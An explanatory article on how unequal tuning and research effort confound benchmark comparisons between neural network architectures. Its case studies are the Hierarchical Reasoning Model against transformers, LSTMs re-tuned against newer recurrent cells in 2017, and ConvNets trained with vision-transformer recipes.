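# How unequal tuning and research investment confound comparisons between neural network architectures

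## How research effort enters a comparison of architectures

A neural network's architecture consists of the operations it applies to an input, their order, and the connections between its parts. Researchers compare two architectures by training a model of each kind and scoring both on the same test. The scores depend both on the architectures and on how much work people have put into getting good results out of each one, and researchers can't separate these two influences from a single pair of scores. This problem is greatest in comparisons with the transformer, the architecture behind most current large language models, because more researchers have worked to improve it than any other design.

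A small model from 2025 illustrates the problem. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, HRM, with 27 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and two coupled modules, loosely modelled on brain regions that work at different speeds. The fast module updates its internal state twice, then the slow module updates once, and this cycle runs twice before the network produces an answer. HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. That was more than twice the score of a transformer in the same training setup. Wang and colleagues credited the gain to the hierarchical design and a mechanism that lets the network refine its answer over several passes.

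In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation that maintains the benchmark, published an independent check titled *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model. The team then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and hold the rest fixed. They replaced the two coupled modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, and the two were level when each network had only one pass at the problem.

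Most of the score came from the refinement loop around the modules, which the original paper had described in little detail. The network makes a prediction, training corrects it, and the network starts again from its own internal state, up to sixteen times. One extra pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports exact figures for the same ablations. The loop raised the score from 19% to 39%, and the hierarchy raised it from 35.7% to 39.0%.

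The loop helped mostly through its effect on training. ARC Prize found that a network trained with sixteen passes but tested with only one still beat a network trained with one pass by more than 15 points. Much of the gain therefore comes from the training recipe (the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, regularisation, initialisation and data handling) and not from the structure of the finished network. Even the remaining 5 points attributed to the hierarchy are doubtful. ARC Prize pointed out that HRM performed more computation than the transformer that replaced it. The transformer also ran inside a pipeline that Wang and colleagues had developed for HRM.

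Results on other tasks are similar. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained transformers of about HRM's size on hard Sudoku puzzles. A transformer with a refinement loop and no hierarchy solved 51.4% of 500 test puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while a single-pass transformer solved at most 0.4%. They picked each baseline's best training checkpoint using those same 500 puzzles, which somewhat inflates the baselines' scores. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, tried separate fast and slow states in language models with 730 million parameters. Scores rose by more than a point on three of ten benchmarks and fell by more than a point on three others. They did no repeat runs and tested only a version in which one module updates both states, so separate modules might still help with language.

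### Measures and architectures

Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and training lowers it. For a language model, loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better for both. A loss of 3.0 means a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to an even choice among 20 tokens at every step.

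Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate for a transformer is six operations per parameter per token of training data, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The estimate assumes that each parameter is used once per token. A looped network uses the same parameters several times per token, so HRM and the transformer still differed in compute when ARC Prize matched them in size.

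A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Bad choices can make a good architecture perform poorly. No general formula gives the right values, so researchers find them by trial and error, and each trial uses compute.

Three families of architecture recur in these comparisons:

- A transformer processes a sequence through attention, in which each position computes a weighted average of information from other positions. Training handles all positions at once, which suits modern chips, but the cost of attention grows with the square of the sequence's length.
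- A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a summary of fixed size forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the most widely used kind, has gates that control what the summary keeps and what it drops. Each step has to wait for the one before it, so training makes poor use of parallel hardware.
- A state-space model also carries a summary of fixed size, but it updates the summary by a linear rule. Linearity lets training compute all the steps in parallel, and the cost grows only in proportion to the sequence's length.

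### Effort as a confounder

In statistics, a confounder is a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with the supposed cause, so that an observer mistakes its effect for the cause's. Research effort is a confounder when the supposed cause is architecture and the outcome is a benchmark score. Research effort here means all the work that improves an architecture's results after its design is fixed.

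Later research greatly improved HRM's measured performance, and HRM's early result attracted that research. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, added a set of techniques to HRM and raised its accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%. Posts about HRM on X passed four million views, and within about sixteen months several groups had analyzed it, simplified it or built successors. A design with an unremarkable first score would probably have received none of that attention, and researchers would have judged it by that score.

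Research effort can raise an architecture's score, but how much effort an architecture attracts also depends partly on its design. If one architecture is easier to improve than another, some of its later advantage is deserved. But researchers may also focus on an architecture because of an accident of timing, or because its first experiment happened to use good settings. That attention can then attract more attention, and economists call the result lock-in. The two cases look the same in a benchmark table.

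### Kinds of effort, and who can equalise them

Hyperparameter search is the easiest kind of research effort to equalise, since one team can give every model the same number of trials. Huang and colleagues did roughly this by training their models on the same data, trying three learning rates and reporting the best. A single setting can have a large effect. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained one HRM-like network on arithmetic puzzles and varied only how far the training signal travels back through the loop. On puzzles outside the training range, one setting gave 71.2% and another gave 17.9%, although both sent the signal through the same number of steps. The best competing architecture scored 36.2%, so changing this setting moved the result by more than the gap between the architectures. These results come from one random seed.

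Designing a recipe takes longer, because it means inventing procedures and not just choosing values. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simplified successor to HRM, scored 87.4% on hard Sudoku puzzles. When she put back HRM's shortcut for computing gradients, which passes the training signal through only the last steps of the loop, the same network scored 56.5%, close to HRM's own score. Procedures used at test time can matter too. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that a majority vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle scored 10.75 points higher than one direct answer from a trained TRM. Researchers can apply an existing recipe to every model in a single paper, but they cannot easily supply the recipe that years of work on a neglected architecture might have produced.

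Component changes are small revisions to parts of a network that keep its overall design. Today's transformers differ from the first ones in how they encode token positions, in the form of their feed-forward layers and in how they normalise internal values. Many groups found these changes over several years. HRM had them from the start because its two modules consist of transformer blocks, and Wang and colleagues gave the same changes to their baselines. An architecture less similar to the transformer can adopt only some of them. For instance, an LSTM can't use rotary position encoding, which acts inside attention, because it has no attention.

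Software and hardware are the hardest kinds of research investment for a single paper to equalize. Engineers have written fast low-level code for attention, and chip makers have built processors around the large matrix multiplications that transformers use. This work changes how long a model's operations take and how much they cost, though not how many it needs. It therefore affects how many experiments a team can run, which in turn affects every other kind of research effort. Counting operations instead of hours corrects for part of this, but it doesn't make up for the experiments that other researchers never ran because their code was slow.

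Researchers can equalise the data, number of training tokens, compute and search budget in one careful paper, but it would take a whole field to equalise the accumulated recipes, components, code and chips. Even matching what a single paper can control takes substantial resources. Huang and colleagues matched parameters, depth and training tokens at one practical scale, and they leave repeat runs and a range of sizes to future work.

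### The compute penalty

A gap in score is a poor measure of how far one architecture lags behind another, since five points may be trivial on one test and enormous on another. A compute penalty is easier to interpret. It compares an alternative architecture with the incumbent, the one that has received the most research. The penalty is how many times as much training compute the alternative needs to match the incumbent's performance.

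Suppose a transformer reaches a loss of 3.0 after 10²⁰ operations and an alternative needs 4 × 10²⁰, a penalty of 4. Someone then spends a month improving the alternative's learning-rate schedule and initialisation, and it now reaches 3.0 after 2 × 10²⁰ operations. The penalty has fallen to 2, although the architecture hasn't changed. A month of similar work on the transformer might raise the penalty again.

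A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute. The size of the compute difference depends on the scaling exponent, which describes how fast loss falls as compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a model whose loss is 2% higher than another's needs about 1.5 times the compute to match it.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) measures an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 2 if the innovation halves the compute needed to reach a given loss. From 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, it estimates a gain of 7.2 for the transformer, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Some of that gain may come from tuning rather than architecture, because the estimate uses published models, whose performance reflects the effort of their builders and predecessors. *On the Origin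 of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on the amount of compute, so a single number may not describe it.

The matched-effort penalty is the relevant figure for judging a design. It is the compute penalty that would remain if both architectures had received equal research effort.

### Two directions of bias

Unequal effort can favour either side of a comparison, but within a single paper it tends to favour the new model. Researchers have spent months with their own model and know which settings it is sensitive to, while they often leave the baseline at its published settings. Shakhvalieva and colleagues are unusually open about this. They chose a batch size (the number of examples the network processes at once) for their own model on each task, up to 8,192, and left the three competing models at 768. Their experiments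 show that this choice can matter. On a task based on Conway's Game of Life, accuracy outside the training data fell from 63.2% to 37.7% when they split each batch of 8,192 into four parts and combined the results, which in principle should make little difference. They state that their main table compares complete recipes and not architectures alone. Many readers will still take it as a ranking of architectures, although it doesn't show how TRM, one of the competing models, would have done with the same tuning.

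Across the field, the bias favours the transformer. Anyone who trains one today starts with initialisation schemes, schedules and normalisation layers that many earlier runs helped to select. An alternative often has to start from the same settings, whether or not they suit it. A shared-recipe comparison, which trains every architecture with the same recipe and tunes none individually, removes the authors' favouritism. But if the recipe was developed around transformers, the result still reflects the field's investment in them. The transformer in ARC Prize's ablation was untuned only in a narrow sense, because years of other people's work had already gone into its blocks.

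The two biases can offset each other, but they don't necessarily cancel, and their relative size varies with the kind of comparison. HRM was an easy case because its modules are transformer blocks. The field's investment was therefore nearly the same on both sides, and most of the difference came from one team's work on one pipeline. ARC Prize was able to correct for that difference about two months after the paper appeared. An LSTM or a state-space model shares much less with the transformer, and swapping components in a finished pipeline doesn't remove the part of the gap due to the field's unequal investment.

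## Older recurrent networks (LSTMs) re-tuned against their successors in 2017

The LSTM dates from 1997, and by 2016 newer recurrent designs had beaten it on the standard language-modelling tests. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) of DeepMind used the same automatic hyperparameter search to tune the LSTM and two of its successors. The LSTM then beat both successors on two datasets, and on a third it beat one and tied with the other.

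### The three cells

A recurrent network's cell is the set of operations that updates its summary of the text so far at every token. An LSTM layer does one gated update per token. Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Highway Networks*, proposed a cell that does several in a row, so the network can change its summary in more complicated ways before reading the next token. With ten updates per token and 23 million parameters, their network reached a test perplexity of 65.4 on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. For the directly comparable baseline, they took an LSTM score of 73.2 from earlier work instead of training their own LSTM. The best LSTM in their table, trained with a modified loss, had scored 68.5. Both LSTMs had 51 million parameters.

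Zoph and Le used a neural network to design the third cell, usually called the NAS cell, in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). This network, the controller, proposed formulas for a cell, and each proposal became a small language model trained on Penn Treebank. The model's score was the reward for training the controller. The search could evaluate up to 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. Zoph and Le then ran a grid search over the best cell's training settings, and the cell scored 64.0 with 25 million parameters and 62.4 with 54 million.

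Penn Treebank has only 887,521 words, and *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) identifies overfitting as a considerable concern at that size. An overfitted network has memorised details of its training text and predicts new text badly. Methods that limit overfitting are called regularisation. The most important one here is dropout, which sets a random part of the network's internal values to zero during training.

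### One search for all three

Melis and colleagues gave each cell a budget of either 10 million or 24 million parameters. They then tuned six hyperparameters: the learning rate, the weight decay (which pulls parameters toward zero), separate dropout rates for the inputs, the recurrent state and the outputs, and the share of the budget used to represent words. LSTMs with several layers had one more dropout rate.

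The tuner was Google Vizier. It trains a network with one combination of settings and records the loss on validation data, text kept out of training and used to choose settings. It uses all the results so far to estimate the loss for untried combinations and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then tries the combinations with the largest expected improvement over the best result.

Tuning a four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials. Melis and colleagues estimated that a grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters would need nearly 8,000 trials to get within 3 points of the same perplexity. They computed this as 6⁵, but the grid has 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, so the tuner saved more trials than they claimed. Few groups in 2017 had enough compute to run even the smaller search for every model in a paper.

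The table gives test perplexities on Penn Treebank, with the best depth for each re-tuned LSTM.

| Cell | Best published by 2016 (parameters) | Re-tuned, 10M | Re-tuned, 24M |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 68.5 (51M) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 (23M) | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 (25M), 62.4 (54M) | 62.7 | 59.7 |

All three cells improved on their published scores at similar or smaller sizes, but the LSTM gained the most, about 10 points, compared with 4.3 for the NAS cell and 3.2 for the highway network. In the published results, a highway network with 23 million parameters beat an LSTM with 51 million, but after re-tuning, an LSTM with 10 million beat a highway network with 24 million. The study matched parameter counts and not training compute, so it can't be used to estimate how much extra compute one architecture needs to match another.

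### How large a difference counts

Two training runs with identical settings give slightly different scores. To measure this variation, Melis and colleagues retrained their best models several times from different random starting points. Scores on Penn Treebank varied by roughly 0.4 perplexity points. Most of that variation remained even with the same starting point, because the hardware adds numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. The limited size of the validation and test sets added another 0.12 to 0.3 points. They concluded that a difference of 1.0 points between models trained this way is statistically robust.

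The LSTM's lead of 3.9 points over the highway network is far above that threshold. Its lead of 1.4 over the NAS cell is only just above it, and part of that lead comes from an uneven comparison. The Penn Treebank experiments tested the LSTM with one, two and four layers but the NAS cell with only one. A single-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 59.5, against 59.7 for the NAS cell, which is a tie. With 10 million parameters, the single-layer LSTM led by 3.1 points, so its advantage over the NAS cell is well supported only at the smaller size.

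Searching over more versions also gives more chances of a lucky run. Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom (2019), in *Mogrifier LSTM*, used the same kind of tuner and found that reruns of the best LSTM settings were on average about 0.7 points worse than the best run from the search. Luck doesn't change the ranking if it improves every cell's score equally, but the LSTM had three searches at each size and the other cells had one, so it may have gained slightly more.

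### Why the highway network gained less

Melis and colleagues admitted that their setup might favour LSTMs. They thought it more likely that the highway network gained less from re-tuning because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. They considered this nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model.

The published record only weakly supports this explanation. For Penn Treebank, Zilly and colleagues list one set of hyperparameters for all their networks and one later change, a lower weight decay for the best network. They ran random searches with 60 settings per model, but on a music dataset. They may well have tried many other settings without reporting them, as most researchers do. The NAS cell fits the explanation less well, because it had gone through a documented grid search and still gained more from re-tuning than the highway network did.

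The setup may also have put the highway network at a disadvantage. Melis and colleagues trained it only with five updates per token, although Zilly and colleagues had found that perplexity kept improving up to ten. A different form of dropout lowered the re-tuned network's perplexity from 62.2 to 61.0. That was still 3 points worse than the best LSTM variant's 58.0, but neither group ran the full search on a ten-update network.

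Zilly and colleagues reported that their recurrent highway network's perplexity fell from 90.6 with one update per token to 65.4 with ten, and they credited the improvement to greater depth. They used the same hyperparameters at every depth and described the one-update version as essentially a basic LSTM variant. A tuned single-layer LSTM later scored 59.5. That LSTM and the one-update network differ in their gates and size, but the 31-point gap suggests that hyperparameters that worked for ten updates were poor for one, so the comparison may have overstated the benefit of depth.

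### Results on other text

Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of Penn Treebank, shows the effect of tuning most clearly. Earlier papers had usually reused their Penn Treebank settings on it. When Melis and colleagues did the same with a single-layer LSTM of 10 million parameters, it had a perplexity of 83.2. With settings tuned on Wikitext-2, the same network scored 69.1. The tuned highway network scored 79.5 and the tuned NAS cell 75.9 at that size, so tuning on Wikitext-2 moved the LSTM from last of the three to first.

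The NAS cell did worse relative to the LSTM on Wikitext-2 than on Penn Treebank, and with 24 million parameters it was 3.9 points behind on Wikitext-2. Melis and colleagues suspected that the cell's design had overfitted to Penn Treebank, since Zoph and Le's search had selected it for its score there, but said they would need deeper NAS networks to be sure. If they were right, an architecture can itself be tuned to a particular dataset, and a later search over training settings won't remove that tuning.

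The third dataset, Enwik8, has 90 million characters of training text from Wikipedia. The metric is bits per character, which is the loss per character with logarithms to base 2. The LSTM and the highway network tied at 1.31 with 27 million parameters and at 1.30 with 46 million. The NAS cell did worse at both sizes, at 1.40 and 1.33, although the paper calls the differences on this dataset minuscule.

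This tie is weak evidence that the LSTM and the highway network are equally good on larger datasets. Melis and colleagues trained for only 14 passes through the text, about a tenth as many as Zilly and colleagues, whose largest network had scored 1.27. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2018) reported 1.232 for an ordinary LSTM of about the same size. Melis and colleagues reached 1.195 with a plain LSTM in 2019. They attributed part of the 2017 shortfall to sending the training signal back only 50 characters, which they had done to fit the model in memory. Neither later paper retrained the highway network, so its best score on Enwik8 with the same improvements is unknown.

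### An independent result with the same cell

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), at Salesforce Research, reached a similar conclusion at the same time, choosing hyperparameters by trial and error instead of with an automatic tuner. In *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, they trained a three-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters to a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank. They expected a finer hyperparameter search to improve the model further.

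The AWD-LSTM has an ordinary LSTM cell with two main changes to its training. Weight-dropping zeroes a random half of the weights that carry the summary from one token to the next, and keeps the same weights at zero for a whole stretch of text. The optimizer also averages the parameters over the later part of training instead of keeping only the final values. Perplexity rose to 68.9 without weight-dropping and to 63.7 without the averaging. One regularisation method, weight-dropping, therefore moved the LSTM from behind the published highway network to well ahead of it.

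This result makes it unlikely that Google's tuner or code was responsible for the LSTM's low perplexity. It doesn't confirm the whole ranking, because Merity and colleagues compared their LSTM with published scores for the other two cells and didn't train those cells with weight-dropping. The LSTM also had a software advantage. Nvidia's library included an LSTM implementation that could be many times faster than a simple one, and Merity and colleagues designed their methods to work with it. People who invented new cells generally had to write their own code.

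### What equal search left open

The 2017 search gave all three cells the same trials within one training recipe, but later work showed that this recipe was far from the best for an LSTM. In 2019, Melis and colleagues used a revised recipe to train a two-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters and got a perplexity of 54.6 on Penn Treebank, 3.7 points better than their 2017 result. Among other changes, they let the training signal go back 70 words instead of 35 and averaged the weights late in training. The same changes might have helped the highway network and the NAS cell more than they helped the LSTM, less, or equally.

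The 2019 paper also shows that some architectures perform better than others even when tuned equally. Its new cell, the Mogrifier, lets the current input and the previous output rescale each other several times before an ordinary LSTM update. It scored 51.0 on Penn Treebank, 3.6 points better than an LSTM of the same size tuned in the same way. Melis and colleagues tried other optimizers and normalisation methods, and the gap stayed the same. On Enwik8, with 48 million parameters, a plain LSTM reached 1.195 bits per character and the Mogrifier reached 1.146. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) revised the training setup and brought the same cell, at the same size, down to 1.094, an improvement about as large as the one from the new design.

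Small datasets probably exaggerate the effect of tuning. In 2018, Merity and colleagues trained 200 models with random hyperparameters on Wikitext-2, a small dataset, using a faster relative of the LSTM. Dropout rates affected the results most, while the number and size of the layers mattered relatively little. A network that sees new text throughout training has less opportunity to memorise, so its dropout settings should matter less.

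The three cells are also similar in design. The highway network extends the LSTM, and Zoph and Le noted many similarities between their machine-designed cell and the LSTM. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) had already tuned six recurrent designs with hundreds to thousands of trials each. All six could store roughly five bits of information about a task per parameter. The simplest, which has no gates, stored slightly more than the LSTM but was much harder to train. A near-tie between recurrent cells is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about networks built on attention. The LSTM that won in 2017 later fell behind transformers as training compute grew.

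Rankings still reverse when models get equal hyperparameter searches. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) compares an HRM-style language model with a transformer that has the same number of parameters. With shared hyperparameters, the transformer's loss was lower by 0.199. After a search over eight combinations of learning rate and warmup for each model, the HRM-style model's loss was lower by 0.235. The paper treats this as evidence of a structural advantage, but eight trials per model is a small search, and the HRM-style model did best at the highest learning rate tested, so its optimum may lie outside the range. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that careful tuning can also almost eliminate differences between architectures in much larger models, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, a scale common in academic research.

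## Convolutional networks trained with vision-transformer recipes

Researchers have run tests similar to the 2017 comparison of recurrent cells on two families of image-recognition networks that are much less closely related. A convolutional network (ConvNet) slides small filters across an image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it, using the same weights at every position. This suits images because nearby pixels usually belong together and an object looks much the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, treats each patch as a token, and connects every patch to every other through attention. It has to learn most spatial structure from data. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) reported that ViTs pretrained on large datasets did very well against the best ConvNets and needed substantially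 less training compute. By 2021 many researchers believed that ViTs had overtaken ConvNets, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes ViTs as scaling better.

Between 2021 and 2023, three groups tested how much of ViTs' lead over ConvNets came from the architecture. Each gave ConvNets something that ViTs already had, such as a modern training recipe, newer components or billions of training images, and then measured the remaining gap.

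### A 2015 architecture with a 2021 recipe

ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015 with 25.6 million parameters, was the usual baseline in papers on new image architectures. These papers usually tested on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The score is the percentage of 50,000 validation images that a network classifies correctly, and the standard score for ResNet-50 was 76.1%. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) raised it to 80.4% by overhauling the training recipe without changing the architecture.

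The new recipe trains the network for 600 passes through the data instead of 90, with a different optimizer, a smoothly falling learning rate and more heavily altered training images. Some of these images combine two pictures, either by averaging them or by pasting part of one onto the other. For a combined image, the usual loss makes the network divide its confidence between the two classes. Wightman and colleagues instead trained it to give a separate yes-or-no answer for each class and counted both classes as present. With 300 passes, this version scored 79.9%, and the best version with the usual loss scored 79.3%.

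Longer training explains only part of the improvement. A version of the recipe with only 100 passes and smaller training images still reached 78.1%. The choice of random seed explains very little, since 100 runs of the 300-pass recipe with different seeds all scored between 79.5% and 80.0%.

Wightman and colleagues describe a model's accuracy as a function f(A, T, N) of its architecture A, its training recipe T and measurement noise N. A fair comparison would give each architecture its own best T, but nobody can search all possible recipes. They approximated this for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a ViT of similar size, by putting significant effort into a 300-pass recipe for each. They then trained both networks with both recipes and got these ImageNet accuracies:

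| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network wins when both are trained with its recipe, so a comparison using a single recipe could have favoured either one. When each network uses its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points. Tuning both networks removed most of the earlier gap of 3.7 points, when the standard figures were 76.1% for ResNet-50 and 79.8% for DeiT-S. On ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 test images, DeiT-S has a larger lead, at 69.2% to 67.9%. The two networks may therefore look closer on the original validation images partly because the recipes were chosen by their scores on those images.

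The ResNet-50 recipe also transferred unevenly to other networks. Without adjustment, it raised the accuracy of the larger ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 82.0% but lowered that of ViT-B, a larger ViT, from 81.8% to 80.4%. Even ResNet-152 needed stronger regularisation to reach its highest accuracy.

### Separating the recipe from the design

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, changed the architecture as well as the training recipe. They first trained ResNets with a recipe close to those of DeiT and the Swin Transformer. Keeping that recipe fixed, they then changed the design step by step to resemble Swin, which restricts attention to small windows and, like a ConvNet, lowers the image's resolution in stages. They never added attention, and they called the final network ConvNeXt.

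The table gives ImageNet accuracy after each cumulative change, for a small and a large network.

| Change | From ResNet-50 | From ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.13% | 78.20% |
| Modern recipe | 78.82% | 81.14% |
| Layers redistributed among stages | 79.36% | 81.33% |
| Input cut into 4×4 patches | 79.51% | 81.59% |
| One filter per channel, wider layers | 80.50% | 81.85% |
| Blocks that widen in the middle | 80.64% | 82.64% |
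| Filters moved earlier and enlarged to 7×7 | 80.57% | 82.30% |
| Smoother and fewer activation functions | 81.27% | 82.71% |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.41% | 83.17% |
| Layer instead of batch normalisation | 81.47% | 83.35% |
| Separate layers for lowering resolution | 81.97% | 83.60% |
| Swin of similar size | 81.30% | 83.50% |

The recipe alone added 2.7 points to the small network, and the design changes together added 3.2. For the large network, the recipe added 2.9 points and the design changes added 2.5. At both sizes, the recipe closed slightly more than half of the original gap to Swin. The design changes closed the rest and put the ConvNet slightly ahead.

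The gains from individual steps are less informative because they depend on the order of the steps. Using one filter per channel nearly halved the small network's computation but lowered its accuracy to 78.28%, and its accuracy recovered only when Liu and colleagues widened the layers. Layer normalisation helped slightly at the end of the sequence, but earlier work found that it performs poorly in an unmodified ResNet. ConvNeXt uses about 10% more computation per image than ResNet-50 (4.49 billion operations against 4.09 billion), which probably explains a little of the design gain.

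Liu and colleagues also pretrained larger versions on about 14 million images, because many researchers expected ConvNets to fall behind with more data. After this pretraining, ConvNeXt-L scored 87.5% on ImageNet, compared with 87.3% for the equivalent Swin. It led by 0.9 points in object detection and 0.2 in segmentation (labelling every pixel). They also tested their blocks in a network that keeps one resolution throughout, like a plain ViT. At 87 million parameters, this version scored 82.0% and the ViT 81.8%.

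### Pretraining at matched compute

Fourteen million images is still a small dataset compared with those used to train the largest ViTs. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained ConvNets on JFT-4B, Google's collection of about four billion labelled images. They used NFNets, a ConvNet family published at about the same time as the first ViTs. They kept the original architecture and training procedure and tuned only simple settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Pretraining runs ranged from 400 to 110,000 core hours on TPU-v4 chips, Google's AI processors. Loss on held-out images fell as a power law of compute, as it does for language models.

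They then trained the networks further on ImageNet and compared the largest with published ViTs:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | TPU-v4 core hours | TPU-v3 core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (ConvNet) | 90.3% | 110,000 | 250,000 (estimate) |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 120,000 (estimate) | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 130,000 (estimate) | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 280,000 (estimate) | over 500,000 |

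Another augmentation technique raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The best reported NFNet trained without extra data had scored 86.8%. Much of the ConvNets' apparent weakness at scale therefore arose because nobody had trained them at that scale. Smith and colleagues concluded that there was no strong evidence that pretrained ViTs beat pretrained ConvNets in a fair evaluation.

The comparison depends on the chip, however. NFNet-F7+ and SoViT-400m/14 have the same accuracy, so the ratio of their training hours is a rough measure of their relative compute. The ConvNet, NFNet-F7+, needs 0.85 times as many hours as the ViT on TPU-v4, but 1.09 times as many on the older TPU-v3. (The paper prints the ConvNet's TPU-v3 figure as 250 hours, evidently a slip for 250,000.) Smith and colleagues acknowledge that NFNets were optimised for TPU-v4 and do less well on other devices.

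ImageNet accuracy also changes little with compute at this level. ViT-G/14 took about 2.3 times as many hours as ViT-g/14 and scored only 0.25 points higher. At that rate, a gain of 0.1 points, or 50 of the 50,000 validation images, corresponds to about 1.4 times the compute. The ViT scores also come from other papers, which used an earlier version of the dataset with about three billion images. The study is therefore good evidence that ConvNets don't need much more compute than ViTs, but it doesn't rule out a modest difference. Smith and colleagues also trained no ViTs on JFT-4B, so they could not compare the two families' scaling exponents.

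### How this method can mislead

Applying newer improvements to an older architecture can overstate its parity with a rival when those improvements include parts of the rival's design. Liu and colleagues adapted all of ConvNeXt's changes from vision transformers. Each change had already appeared in ConvNet research, but nobody had combined them. ConvNeXt is good evidence that a network can match Swin without attention, which is useful to someone choosing a network, but much weaker evidence that ConvNet research would have reached the same accuracy without transformers to copy. Swin had also borrowed its local windows and stages from ConvNets.

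The method can also overstate parity when researchers improve only one of the architectures. The plain ViT that scored 81.8% in Liu and colleagues' comparison was DeiT-B. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.8% for a later version, DeiT-III-Base, and 84.2% for its own ViT with components from the past five years. Those scores are about 2 points above that of the single-resolution ConvNeXt that matched the plain ViT in 2022, but that ConvNeXt hadn't received the same further work. The standard ConvNeXt-B, which has stages, scored 83.8% in 2022.

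A borrowed recipe that doesn't suit the older architecture can make it look further behind than it is. With 300 passes through the training data, ResNet-50 scored 78.4% with DeiT's recipe and 78.8% with Liu and colleagues' similar one, but 79.9% with the recipe Wightman and colleagues tuned for it. Measured from 79.9%, ConvNeXt's design adds about 2.1 points rather than 3.2. The lower figure could be too low, because nobody in these studies searched as thoroughly for a recipe that suited ConvNeXt. Liu and colleagues used weight averaging for the finished ConvNeXt but had to leave it out of their step-by-step experiments, because it severely hurt networks with batch normalisation.

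Sometimes the recipe fails altogether. In masked training, the network sees an image with some parts hidden and learns to predict something about those parts. *BenthicDINO* (2026), a study of sonar images, reports that when researchers apply this directly to ConvNeXt, many internal channels go dead or saturate, and the rest become redundant. ConvNeXt V2 avoids the problem by adding a new normalisation layer and using convolutions that skip the hidden areas. A comparison that used the original ConvNeXt would have measured this incompatibility rather than what a ConvNet can learn from masked images. ViTs have needed similar help with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching outputs for altered copies of an image. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) recounts that researchers first developed this method on ConvNets and had to adjust ViTs before it worked well on them.

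### Whether parity has held

ConvNets and ViTs remain close on classification when trained only on ImageNet. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compares such models on recognising fragmented objects. ConvNets averaged 32.5% and ViTs 31.2%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, gives a less even result. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a ViT with 7 billion parameters trained on about 1.7 billion Instagram images. Its developers then distilled it into smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts, training them to reproduce its internal features. The base-sized networks have similar parameter counts, 86 million for the ViT and 89 million for the ConvNeXt, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). On ImageNet with revised labels, the ViT scored 89.3% and the ConvNeXt 88.5% or 89.2%, depending on image resolution. The ViT also estimated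 depth more accurately and led by 51.8 to 46.3 on ADE20k, a segmentation test.

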